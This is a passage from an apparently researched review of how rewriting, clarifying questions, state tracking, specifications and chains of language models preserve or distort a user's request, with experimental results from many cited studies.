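| Conversation shortened by another compression tool | 0.392 |
| Conversation and STATEFORGE's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation and a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Final task in a single message | 0.778 |

STATEFORGE raised the number of fully correct answers from 33 to 46 out of 125. The 95% interval for the gain in mean score is 0.030 to 0.171, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. STATEFORGE closed about a quarter of the gap between giving the request over a conversation and giving it in a single message. The compression tools helped little or not at all, perhaps because a shorter history can still contain both the $200 limit and the $250 limit.

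The method also needs at least one extra model call after every user message, and a simpler method may work as well. In a rerun, STATEFORGE scored 0.428, while a neutral recap with the same number of calls and a matching token budget scored 0.441, a difference well within chance. The experiments support restating the requirements before answering, but they don't show that STATEFORGE's structured list is the best way to restate them. Scores for the same model also vary between the paper's experiments. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.240 on medium conversations in the eight-model comparison and 0.367 here, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

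### Why restating can help

A rewriter given the whole conversation has more information than one given a single prompt, which may be why longer histories seemed to improve the chat rewrites. But Zhang and colleagues' generator also had the whole conversation, so the list gave it no new information. The list helped by resolving the contradictions in advance, so the generator didn't have to do so while solving the task.

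Contradictions lower accuracy even when the user resolves them clearly. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in which the user proposes a change and then rejects it. In one, the user is buying four bags, suggests two instead, then decides to stay with four, so the correct answer remains $300. Average accuracy was 55.4% when the user revealed the task without interruption, 51.0% when the user interrupted it with two clarifying questions, and 47.4% when the user proposed and rejected a change. The rejected content appeared in about 60% of the new wrong answers.

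Accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the task, the proposal and the rejection were all in one message. This suggests that a restatement should usually leave out the museum, rather than say that the user considered one and rejected it.

### Whether to keep the old conversation

Tests by Laban and colleagues suggest that earlier messages in a conversation can hurt a model's performance even after the request is restated correctly. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the instructions came in pieces and 76.6 when a final message repeated them all. It scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces all at once in a new conversation. Repeating all the earlier instructions in each message raised the score only from 59.1 to 65.3. This test is more realistic than adding a final recap, because a system can't know which message will be the user's last. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model for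 a summary of everything they have said and take it to a new chat.

Tack and colleagues found a smaller gap with GPT-5.5. On database queries after task switches, an exact recap at every turn raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports on conversations in which a user had pressed a false claim. Retracting the claim restored normal answers in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored them in 11, and deleting it restored them in all 14.

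In one contrary result, from Zhang and colleagues' tests with live tools, restating the final request at the end raised the score from 0.594 to 0.720, about the same as when the request never changed (0.697). But the share of tasks completed perfectly stayed at 19%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested a replacement design in which a rewriter turns the conversation into one complete request. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, this raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9. An ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's average only to 54.7. The rewriter followed rules that another model had derived from failed conversations with this simulated user, paired with the correct complete requests, and a real user's habits may be harder to learn.

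Replacing the conversation also loses anything that exists only in the assistant's replies. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives the example of someone who discusses several laptops and then asks, "Which is better?" A compressed history may keep the budget and the rejected laptop but omit who suggested each one and how the user reacted. The loss is worse when an assistant uses tools. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, removing the assistant's messages from customer-service tasks reduced the success rate to zero for all three models in the main comparison, because it also removed the results of the assistant's checks. Rebuilding the context from a list of requirements and a record of those results prevented this, but did no better than keeping everything.

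### When the list is wrong

Suppose the tracker misses "Let's skip the museum." The museum stays on the list, and the next update starts from there. If the user then asks for dinner reservations, the new message gives the tracker no reason to remove the museum, so the assistant may choose a restaurant near it and plan Saturday around its opening hours. Each new choice makes the museum look more like part of the plan. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where a user corrects an assumption but the plan and the half-written code still follow the old one.

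If a tracker handles each change correctly 95% of the time, and nothing later repairs its mistakes, the chance that the list is fully correct after ten changes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Errors can accumulate in the same way when several models rewrite a request in turn.

A bad list can also lead to worse results than no list. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, trackers with two and four billion parameters led to scores of 0.156 and 0.312, both below the 0.367 that the same generator had scored earlier without a list. One round of training raised the smallest tracker's score from 0.266 to 0.445 under a different test procedure, so a small model can learn the task.

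A restated request can pick up errors from the assistant's own replies. *Agentic Context Management* tested a tracker that lists the user's requirements based on the user's messages alone. Accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems was 80% with this list added to the conversation and 60% without it. When the tracker could also see the assistant's replies, accuracy fell to 40%, apparently because it copied the assistant's mistakes into the list as if they were the user's requirements. These were single runs on small samples, but programming and database tasks showed similar drops. Telling the tracker to ignore the replies did not solve the problem.

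If the tracker misses "Let's skip the museum," it can still correct the list later if it rebuilds the list from all the user's messages each time instead of updating the previous version. Giving the generator those messages along with the list could also allow it to leave out the museum, but this brings back the superseded requirements. The most direct safeguard is to show the list to the user, who could quickly delete the museum, but none of these experiments had a real user check it.

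## Specifications before code: guessing, asking and formalizing

A program has to do something in every situation, so a model that writes code must settle every choice the request leaves open. Suppose a user types, "Write a function that suggests start times for a one-hour meeting, given the day's events." The user has to leave at 17:00 and needs 15 minutes between meetings, but mentions neither. The calendar has one event, from 10:00 to 11:00, and the function suggests times on the hour and half hour.

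The model can write the code directly from the user's prompt, or a rewriter can first write a specification that describes what the program must do. The rewriter can fill gaps in the prompt by guessing or by asking the user.

| Route | Latest suggestion | First suggestion after the 11:00 finish |
|---|---|---|
| Code at once | 16:30, so the meeting runs past 17:00 | 11:00, with no gap |
| Guess a specification, then code | 16:00 | 11:00, with no gap |
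| Ask, write the specification, then code | 16:00 | 11:30 |

The guessed specification gets the closing time right because most people would make the same assumption. It gets the gap between meetings wrong, but the user could correct the sentence "A meeting may start as soon as another ends" before any code is written.

### The three routes compared

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares these routes on 341 projects. A language model assembled a detailed requirements document for each project from existing benchmark material, and two of the researchers checked it. The documents averaged 193 requirements. A model then reduced each document to a vague request of about 13 tokens.

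GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new requirements document from the vague request, either by guessing or by asking up to 20 rounds of questions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then used the same model to build the software. The table gives each score on its benchmark's own scale.

| Projects | Request only | Guessed document | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| 100 small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
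| 101 websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Asking produced the best software in all three groups, but the "user" was another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that had the full requirements document. The material that document was based on could include the benchmark's grading criteria, so an answer might reveal them. The last column shows how much asking can help when the user is exceptionally well informed.

The guessed document contained no new information about the user's intent, yet it also raised every score. It probably led Codex to build features that most such games or websites have, which the graders rewarded. The researchers had no single-pass baseline with the same amount of planning, so some of the gain may come from extra work. They also did not test giving Codex the user's answers without a document, which would have separated the value of the answers from the value of writing them up.

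Models that asked a higher share of useful questions did not always write better documents. Chen and colleagues gave each document 1 for every requirement it covered, 0 for every one it omitted and −1 for every one it contradicted, then averaged these scores. Across six models, asking questions raised the average from 0.212 to 0.494. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of useful questions, 33.4%, but its documents scored only 0.357, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, 19.6%, and the highest document score, 0.727. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored highest when it asked no questions, so much of its advantage seems to come from better guesses.

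The simulated user's behavior also affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's documents scored 0.842 with a precise expert, 0.681 with a user who gave vague answers and 0.659 with one who changed their mind.

### Getting a model to ask

To avoid needless questions, a system needs a way to tell which requests are unclear. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this by having a model write several programs for the same request and running them all on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the system keeps one of the programs. If they differ, the model compares the programs, works out what was unclear and asks the user about it. The system then adds the questions and answers to the original request, so the user's own words stay in the prompt.

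This check flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as ambiguous. GPT-4 solved 70.96% of all the problems from the original requests and 80.80% when people answered clarifying questions, a gain of about 42 problems. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, reached 73.77%.

The ten people who answered the questions inferred the user's intent from test cases that the researchers also used to grade the programs. In an automated version, a language model saw the same tests and answered as the user, and the result was 78.69%. In both versions, the answers could give GPT-4 information from the tests that it did not have when it worked alone.

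The check can also miss an ambiguity if the model is confident in one reading, because the sampled programs will then tend to agree even if that reading is wrong. Mu and colleagues give the example of a request to sort a list that doesn't specify ascending or descending order. If every sampled program sorts in ascending order, the outputs agree and the system doesn't ask a question, even if the user wanted descending order.

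Another system, TiCoder, generates test cases that help the user clarify the request, according to *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025). For the meeting function, one test might count 11:00 as a valid suggestion when an event ends at 11:00. A user who wanted a gap between events but had not thought to mention it could reject that test immediately.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested clarifying questions on larger programs. GPT-4o shortened each of 500 GitHub issues, which are bug reports or change requests, until a coding agent should no longer be able to solve it. Agents then worked from the full issue, the short version, or the short version with a chance to ask questions. GPT-4o again played the user, with access to the full issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change.

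When agents asked questions, they solved up to 74% more issues than with the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. But the prompt for this test told the agents that the user had useful hidden details and to ask for them. The short issues were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to keep some error messages or code, so asking may help less in practice.

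In a separate test, agents received either a full or a shortened issue and had to decide whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt told them that success depended on doing so.

| Model | Vague issues where it failed to ask, neutral prompt (%) | The same, strong prompt (%) | Full issues where it asked anyway, strong prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
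| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 66 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 6 | 93 |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became reliably selective. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging when to ask. The comparison of the three routes doesn't show whether they are, because its models were told to ask.

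Claude Sonnet 4 also asked fewer questions than Qwen 3 Coder to obtain about the same amount of information. It explored the code first and then asked about what it could not find there, averaging four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six when a prompt forced it to ask. It sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and then searched the code for them anyway.

### What to write down

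A model doesn't need to ask about choices it would get right by default. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get unstated requirements right. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20.

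In 41.1% of combinations of requirement, model and prompt, the model met the requirement more than 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. Models were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, than those that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveler about bad weather.

A model that guessed a requirement correctly could also stop meeting it after an update. When the researchers switched to a newer version of a model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for that. Unstated requirements depend on the model's default behavior, which can change with each version. Yang and colleagues suggest that updates tend to improve instruction following, which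 helps only with the requirements in the prompt. Accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much between prompts as accuracy on stated ones.

Models meet each requirement less often when a prompt contains many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. If successes were independent, an answer would satisfy all 19 requirements about 78% of the time at the 98.7% rate, but only about 5% at the 85.0% rate.

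Some requirements conflict, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other rules about its format. Others don't obviously conflict, but the model seems to neglect them because it has too many instructions to follow at once. An automatic search for the best subset of requirements to include raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The search often dropped format requirements, which models tend to meet anyway. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but a rewriter that adds every requirement it can think of may still make the model more likely to miss the important ones.

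Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which details are worth writing down. They had 72 people with training in software requirements write programs with GPT-4o. Half of them worked on a meeting-slot function much like the one above. One group could start prompting immediately. Another first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third used a longer template that also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behavior, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

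The short template reduced failures on 33 hidden tests per task by 8.7%, and the long one by 47.2%. This fits the results on unstated requirements. A model can often infer the basic inputs and outputs but is less likely to guess what should happen in an unusual case.

All participants read the same short task description and had no access to anyone's private intent. The researchers wrote the hidden tests from that description and "plausible domain rules." The long template helped people think of rules that most programmers would expect, but it would not have revealed that a particular user needs 15 minutes between meetings.

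The template also made people better judges of the code. Without explicit rules, participants overestimated their programs' scores on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. Those who used the long template wrote better programs and judged them more cautiously.

### Specification-driven development

Several coding tools now make writing a specification a standard step. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) lists GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro among them and distinguishes three ways of working. In spec-first development, the specification guides the first version of the code, which may later depart from it. In spec-anchored development, the team maintains both and uses tests to keep them consistent. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and a model generates the code from it.

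Specifications are attractive because developers can review them before an agent writes any code. But small differences in wording can matter. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports one practitioner saying that their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

Spec-driven development has less independent evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, note that most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners and collected specification files from 73,030 public code repositories. They found that implementation details may help an agent but also make a specification go out of date. The practitioners mostly described checking code against the specification when they completed a change, not over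 time.

*Spec Kit Agents* (2026) tested one such workflow on 300 GitHub issues. The workflow solved 56.5% of them, and 58.2% with added checks against the existing code, about five more issues. Both versions used specifications, so the comparison measures only the effect of the checks.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares a pipeline that writes a specification with one that doesn't. The task was to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy that the agent could run but not read. In the ordinary pipeline, one agent explores the program and writes code, in any order. In SpecFirst, one agent explores the program and writes a specification, then another writes the code. The second agent also receives the documentation and the working program, so it can check the specification against both.

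On 200 programs and with four models, SpecFirst improved the share of tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3%. Both versions could obtain the same information, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The examples suggest that a written specification helped agents keep track of what they had read. In one run without one, an agent read a full list of function groups early on but never returned to six of them, and 126 tests failed as a result. However, SpecFirst's separate exploration stage could run for up to 1,000 turns, so some of the gain may come from extra effort.

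### Formal specifications

A formal specification describes a program's required behavior in logic. A tool called a verifier can then try to prove that the code meets it for every permitted input, whereas a test checks only one. The main parts are a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. For the meeting function, let S be the list of suggested start times and d the length of the meeting. A model might write this postcondition:

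- For every s in S, 9:00 ≤ s and s + d ≤ 17:00.
- For every s in S and every event from a to b, s + d ≤ a or s ≥ b.

The verifier would accept a useless program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no start times that could violate either condition. A third condition can fix that by requiring S to include every half-hour start that satisfies the other two. But the specification still lacks the 15-minute gap, so the verifier would now accept a program that suggests 11:00 and reject the one the user wants, which leaves out 11:00.

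In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write formal specifications that match what people asked for. They used 500 programming-contest problems and human-written solutions to them, 500 correct and 903 faulty. They gave three models a problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and turned off the models' built-in reasoning.

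Success meant different things for correct and faulty programs. For a correct program, the verifier had to accept the specification's syntax and prove that the program met it. An incomplete specification could pass this test, as the two-line version above would for a correct meeting function.

The proof should fail for a faulty program, because the program doesn't do what the problem asks. But a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong, so the researchers also checked the specification on test runs. To pass, the specification had to reject more than 40% of the runs in which the program gave a wrong answer. This standard is lenient, and it set no limit on how many right answers the specification could reject.

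| Method | Successes on correct programs | Successes on faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 277 of 1,500 (18.47%) | 676 of 2,709 (24.95%) |
| Two stages | 248 (16.53%) | 680 (25.10%) |
| Two stages with refinement | 364 (24.27%) | 799 (29.49%) |

In the two-stage method, the model first works out the expected conditions from the problem description alone, then sees the program and writes the full specification. This lowered the number of successes on correct programs for all three models and made almost no difference overall on faulty ones, even though starting from the description should make it harder for the program's mistakes to influence the specification.

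Refinement adds a loop in which the model revises the specification using the verifier's result or error message, and a second model call judges whether to stop. This helped all three models on correct programs, where a failed proof usually means that the specification needs work. But the researchers did not test refinement without the two stages, so the gain may have little to do with splitting the task. In a later comparison, refinement with GPT-5.5 used about 111,000 tokens per program, compared with 13,000 for one prompt.

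When the program is faulty, a failed proof may be the right result. A model that keeps revising the specification until the proof succeeds may end up describing the bug. To prevent this, the judge could stop the loop after a failed proof. Refinement raised total successes from 680 to 799, but GPT-5.5's successes fell from 256 to 251, even though it wrote more specifications with valid syntax. Its success rate peaked after the first revision, and the researchers suggest that later revisions may have moved some specifications toward the faulty code.

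Even without refinement, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass verification. Wang and colleagues classified 74 of these as too weak to expose the bug and 111 as misled, meaning they described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem required.

A specification can even be easier to verify when it ignores the request. On the correct programs, the models had 341 successes when they were given only the code, compared with 277 when they were also given the problem description. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the program computes its size with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, which made the proof trivial. When it was also given the description, it wrote a step-by-step definition that was closer to the problem, but the verifier could not prove that the definition matched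 the formula.

### What tests, examples and users can catch

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether specifications accept examples of right outputs and reject examples of wrong ones, as a good specification should. For the meeting function, an empty list on a free day is a useful wrong output to test, because a specification that accepts it is too weak.

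The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of 164 problems. But showing that a specification accepted a correct output required a formal proof, which a language model had to find. Even with experts' handwritten specifications, the best model at finding these proofs completed all of them for only 50 problems. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

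The table shows how different checks would handle the two faults in the meeting specification.

| Check | An empty list is always acceptable | The 15-minute gap is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the code meets the specification | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tests that a model writes from the specification | Catch it if one expects a suggestion on a free day | Miss it |
| User's example: after an event ending at 11:00, suggest 11:30 first | Catches it | Catches it |
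| User reads the specification | Catches it if they notice that a rule is absent | Catches it if they remember the gap |

A model that writes both the specification and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each, so their agreement is weak evidence that either matches the user's intent. An example from the user is independent evidence of that intent, but only for the situation it covers. Reading the whole specification covers more, though few people would carefully check 193 requirements. A system could instead look for a few cases in which plausible programs behave differently, as *ClarifyGPT* does to find questions, and show those cases to the user. But they won't reveal the problem if every program the system samples leaves out the gap.

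In *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation*, Dhingra, Menon and Antony (2026) describe a staged process in which a model wrote specifications for real projects at an Australian wholesaler and reviewers checked each part before the model continued. These were ordinary technical documents, not formal specifications. Dhingra and colleagues adopted the process after single prompts had produced documents with generic text, missing sections and unstated assumptions, but they did not measure how often this happened. The staged process reduced the work on 15 documents from 793 hours to 300, although four of the original times were estimates.

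Reviewers rated the documents 74.3% accurate on average. Accuracy was 91% for the one document in the simplest group and 62.5% for the four in the most complex group, so the specifications that were probably hardest to review were also the least accurate.

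## Passing a request through several models

Suppose a request contains ten requirements, three models rewrite it in turn, and each requirement has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite. The chance that all ten reach the end is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. On average 9.4 of the ten survive, so a test that measures the share of requirements preserved would give this pipeline 94%, although nearly half of its users would get a result missing something they asked for.

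The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but one careless summary may drop several requirements together, so the losses fall on fewer requests. The chance of keeping all ten requirements would be 0.98³, or 94%, if they always survived or disappeared together, and only 41% if no request ever lost more than one. The calculation also treats all requirements and steps alike, but "two beds" is probably harder to lose than "quiet," and a requirement that survives the first rewrite may by then be worded in a way that later models keep. Additions aren't counted, so a rewriter that preserves every requirement and adds two restaurant dinners gets a perfect score.

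If every step also receives the original request, a later model can put back what an earlier one dropped. Let pₙ be the chance that a requirement is present after n rewrites, and let r be the chance that a step restores it if it is missing. Then

pₙ₊₁ = 0.98pₙ + r(1 − pₙ),

which settles at r ÷ (r + 0.02). The table shows the chance that all ten requirements are present, still assuming independence between them.

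| Rewrites | Original withheld (r = 0) | Half of omissions restored (r = 0.5) | Nearly all restored (r = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 55% | 71% | 82% |
| 10 | 13% | 68% | 82% |
| 20 | 2% | 68% | 82% |

A long chain of models will almost certainly lose part of a request unless each step can also see the original. With that access, extra steps soon stop mattering, even if each step detects only half of the omissions. Bu and colleagues, who tested this kind of access to the original, report that pipelines can lose up to 40 points of accuracy at the handoffs between stages.

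### Telephone games with language models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 calls to the same language model, with each call receiving only the previous text. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The experiment used six models and repeated each combination of model, text and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

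The researchers tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Rephrasing changed these properties least, and continuing the texts changed them most. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Results from a single step could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

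Perez and colleagues call the value that texts move toward an attractor. To locate it, they fit a straight line to the results,

final value = I + s × initial value,

which puts the attractor at I ÷ (1 − s) and gives it a strength of 1 − s. If I is 600 characters and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 1,000 characters. A text of 2,000 characters then shrinks to 1,400, and one of 500 grows to 800. A strength of 1 means only that the end doesn't depend on the start, which would also be true if chains ended at random lengths. For toxicity, the texts did gather in a narrow band, so that pull looks real. None of these measures shows whether the facts in a text survived.

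Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, checked whether facts survived when two small models translated 450 short documents into another language and back 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the vehicle. After ten rounds through Thai, the article said a bus had been fined. After 100, it said a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. Translating through French, German or Dutch preserved the facts much better than through Thai or Chinese. In the hardest set-up, where each round went through four languages, only 5.4% of the claims in the text still matched the source after ten rounds.

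Translation is an odd stand-in for prompt rewriting, but the researchers also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Accuracy fell there too and was still falling at the end. In the translation chains, a stricter prompt that forbade additions, omissions and changes reduced the loss. So did lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. That result fits poorly with the paper's claim that degradation is inevitable. The models tested also had only seven to nine billion parameters.

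Stronger models can pass on facts almost perfectly when that is their only task. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, put work briefs containing 12 facts through six successive rewrites in five formats. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and all of them in ordinary prose when told to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model kept between 61% and 82%. At 97.3% retention, all 12 facts would survive in only 72% of briefs if losses were independent.

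The small model also did best with the precise instruction, keeping 96.2% of facts in the first rewrite and 81.7% after six. With JSON, a structured format with fixed labels for each kind of fact, it kept 80.0% in the first rewrite but lost only 4.7 points over the next five. JSON was still behind after six rewrites, but the gap had narrowed enough that it might come out ahead in a longer chain, which Zeng did not test.

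Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. By the data processing inequality, later steps could not recover the original name because the message no longer contained it. The error did no measurable damage to the other 11 facts, though nothing else in the brief depended on that name.

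Most pipelines do more than copy text. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen when stages transform the content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that frontier models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, degraded a document by 25% on average over 20 rounds of delegated work. The exception was Python code, which 17 of 19 models handled without loss. A rewriter that expands or restructures a request transforms it, so Zeng's near-perfect scores probably overestimate how well it will preserve the request.

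### When drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift stopped growing, which seems to contradict the telephone experiments. In one of their tasks, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while new messages pushed for a chattier style. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's next-word probabilities with GPT-4.1's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match.

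The divergence fluctuated around a steady level. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the three models' average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's scores for how well they stuck to the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. A model can therefore still be far from the goal after its drift has levelled off.

These were continuing conversations, so the model could still read its original instructions at every turn. This setup resembles the columns of the first table in which later steps can restore what earlier ones lost, and the losses level off in both. In Perez and Mohamed's chains, each step had only the latest version. The two sets of results are compatible, and the difference between them is a good reason to pass the original request to every step.

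The theory in *Drift No More?* is weaker than its measurements. Dongre and colleagues fit the change in divergence from one turn to the next as

ΔD = a + bD,

and read a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. But if D simply varied at random around a fixed average, b would be about −1, which is close to their estimates for GPT-4.1 (−0.96) and Llama 3.1 70B (−1.05). The fit shows that drift isn't growing, but it doesn't show that anything is correcting it. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b is −2.44, which taken literally means swings that get larger every turn. The estimated long-run level for the 70B model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

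*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) tests handoffs between agents, which are models that can take several steps and use tools. Each agent received the previous agent's opinion and could also judge the evidence itself. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the opinion an agent received differed from the one it would have formed from the evidence alone. The agent changed the opinion in 42% of those cases, and on average moved it 24% of the way toward its own judgment. Access to the evidence therefore helps, but an agent may still largely follow the opinion it receives.

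The explanation attached to an opinion contributed more to the drift than the numerical rating did. Removing the explanation cut the drift from 0.097 to 0.021, while removing the rating instead cut it only to 0.067. A rewriter that writes "England, since most visitors mean the university city" may therefore mislead the next model more than one that writes only "England."

### Random loss and a steady push

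Over several rewrites, random changes partly cancel out, but changes in the same direction add up. If each rewrite moves a text by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the typical distance after n rewrites is σ√n. If each moves it by b in the same direction, the distance is nb. After 25 rewrites, these distances are 5σ and 25b. Running a pipeline several times can reveal random losses because the results will differ, but it won't reveal a consistent bias because the same error will appear in every run.

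Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that a single edit by a language model can shift the opinion a post expresses. They gave nine models social media posts that people had written about contested topics, and asked for clear, concise versions that kept the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each post's opinion before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

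All nine models pushed opinions in particular directions, although the effect was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved posts toward support on every topic in the main test except atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted the direction of its edits (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed positive views when asked but tended to make people's posts more negative.

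Some of the measured shift could come from style, because the classifiers were trained on human writing and the edited posts were more polished. But the shift on abortion weakened or reversed when the researchers gave the models a more conservative viewpoint, so the scores also reflect meaning.

The study concerns drafts for people to read rather than prompts for another model to carry out, so its numbers don't measure how much prompt rewriters alter requests. It does show that telling a model to preserve meaning is a weak safeguard. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

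Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. Let λ be the weight people give to their own initial opinion, and m the share of each opinion that an edit keeps. In a simple version of the model, the population's average opinion shifts by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the effect of one round of edits. With m at 0.9, this is 1.9 times if λ is 0.3 and 4.7 times if λ is 0.1. Holding on to a starting opinion limits the shift in the same way that keeping the original request limits drift in a pipeline. In simulations on a real social network, the shift reached up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

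### Briefs in two research systems

OpenAI's deep research pipeline, described in the first section, has two handoffs before research begins. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* builds a version of the pipeline from several agents, in which the clarifying model has instructions to ask two or three questions. If a user requests research on quiet places to stay in Cambridge and the model asks about dates and budget, it may remain unclear whether the user means Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts.

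OpenAI's sample instructions have the rewriter write in the first person, as the user. "I prefer official hotel websites" and "I would like a comparison table" can then appear beside "I want somewhere quiet," and the research model has no way to distinguish what the user said from what the rewriter added. Attaching the original request and the user's answers, labeled as the user's own words, would fix this.

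In 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that plans how to handle a request and briefs three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Early briefs were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

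Giving subagents parallel briefs avoids passing the request through a long chain of models, but every subagent still needs any requirement that applies to the whole request. If a budget limit has a 98% chance of appearing in each of five briefs, the chance that it appears in all five is about 90%.

Delegation can still improve results. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The advantage may therefore come largely from using more tokens, which is why Tran and Kiela's comparison holds the budget equal. Anthropic also says that multi-agent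 systems are poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context.

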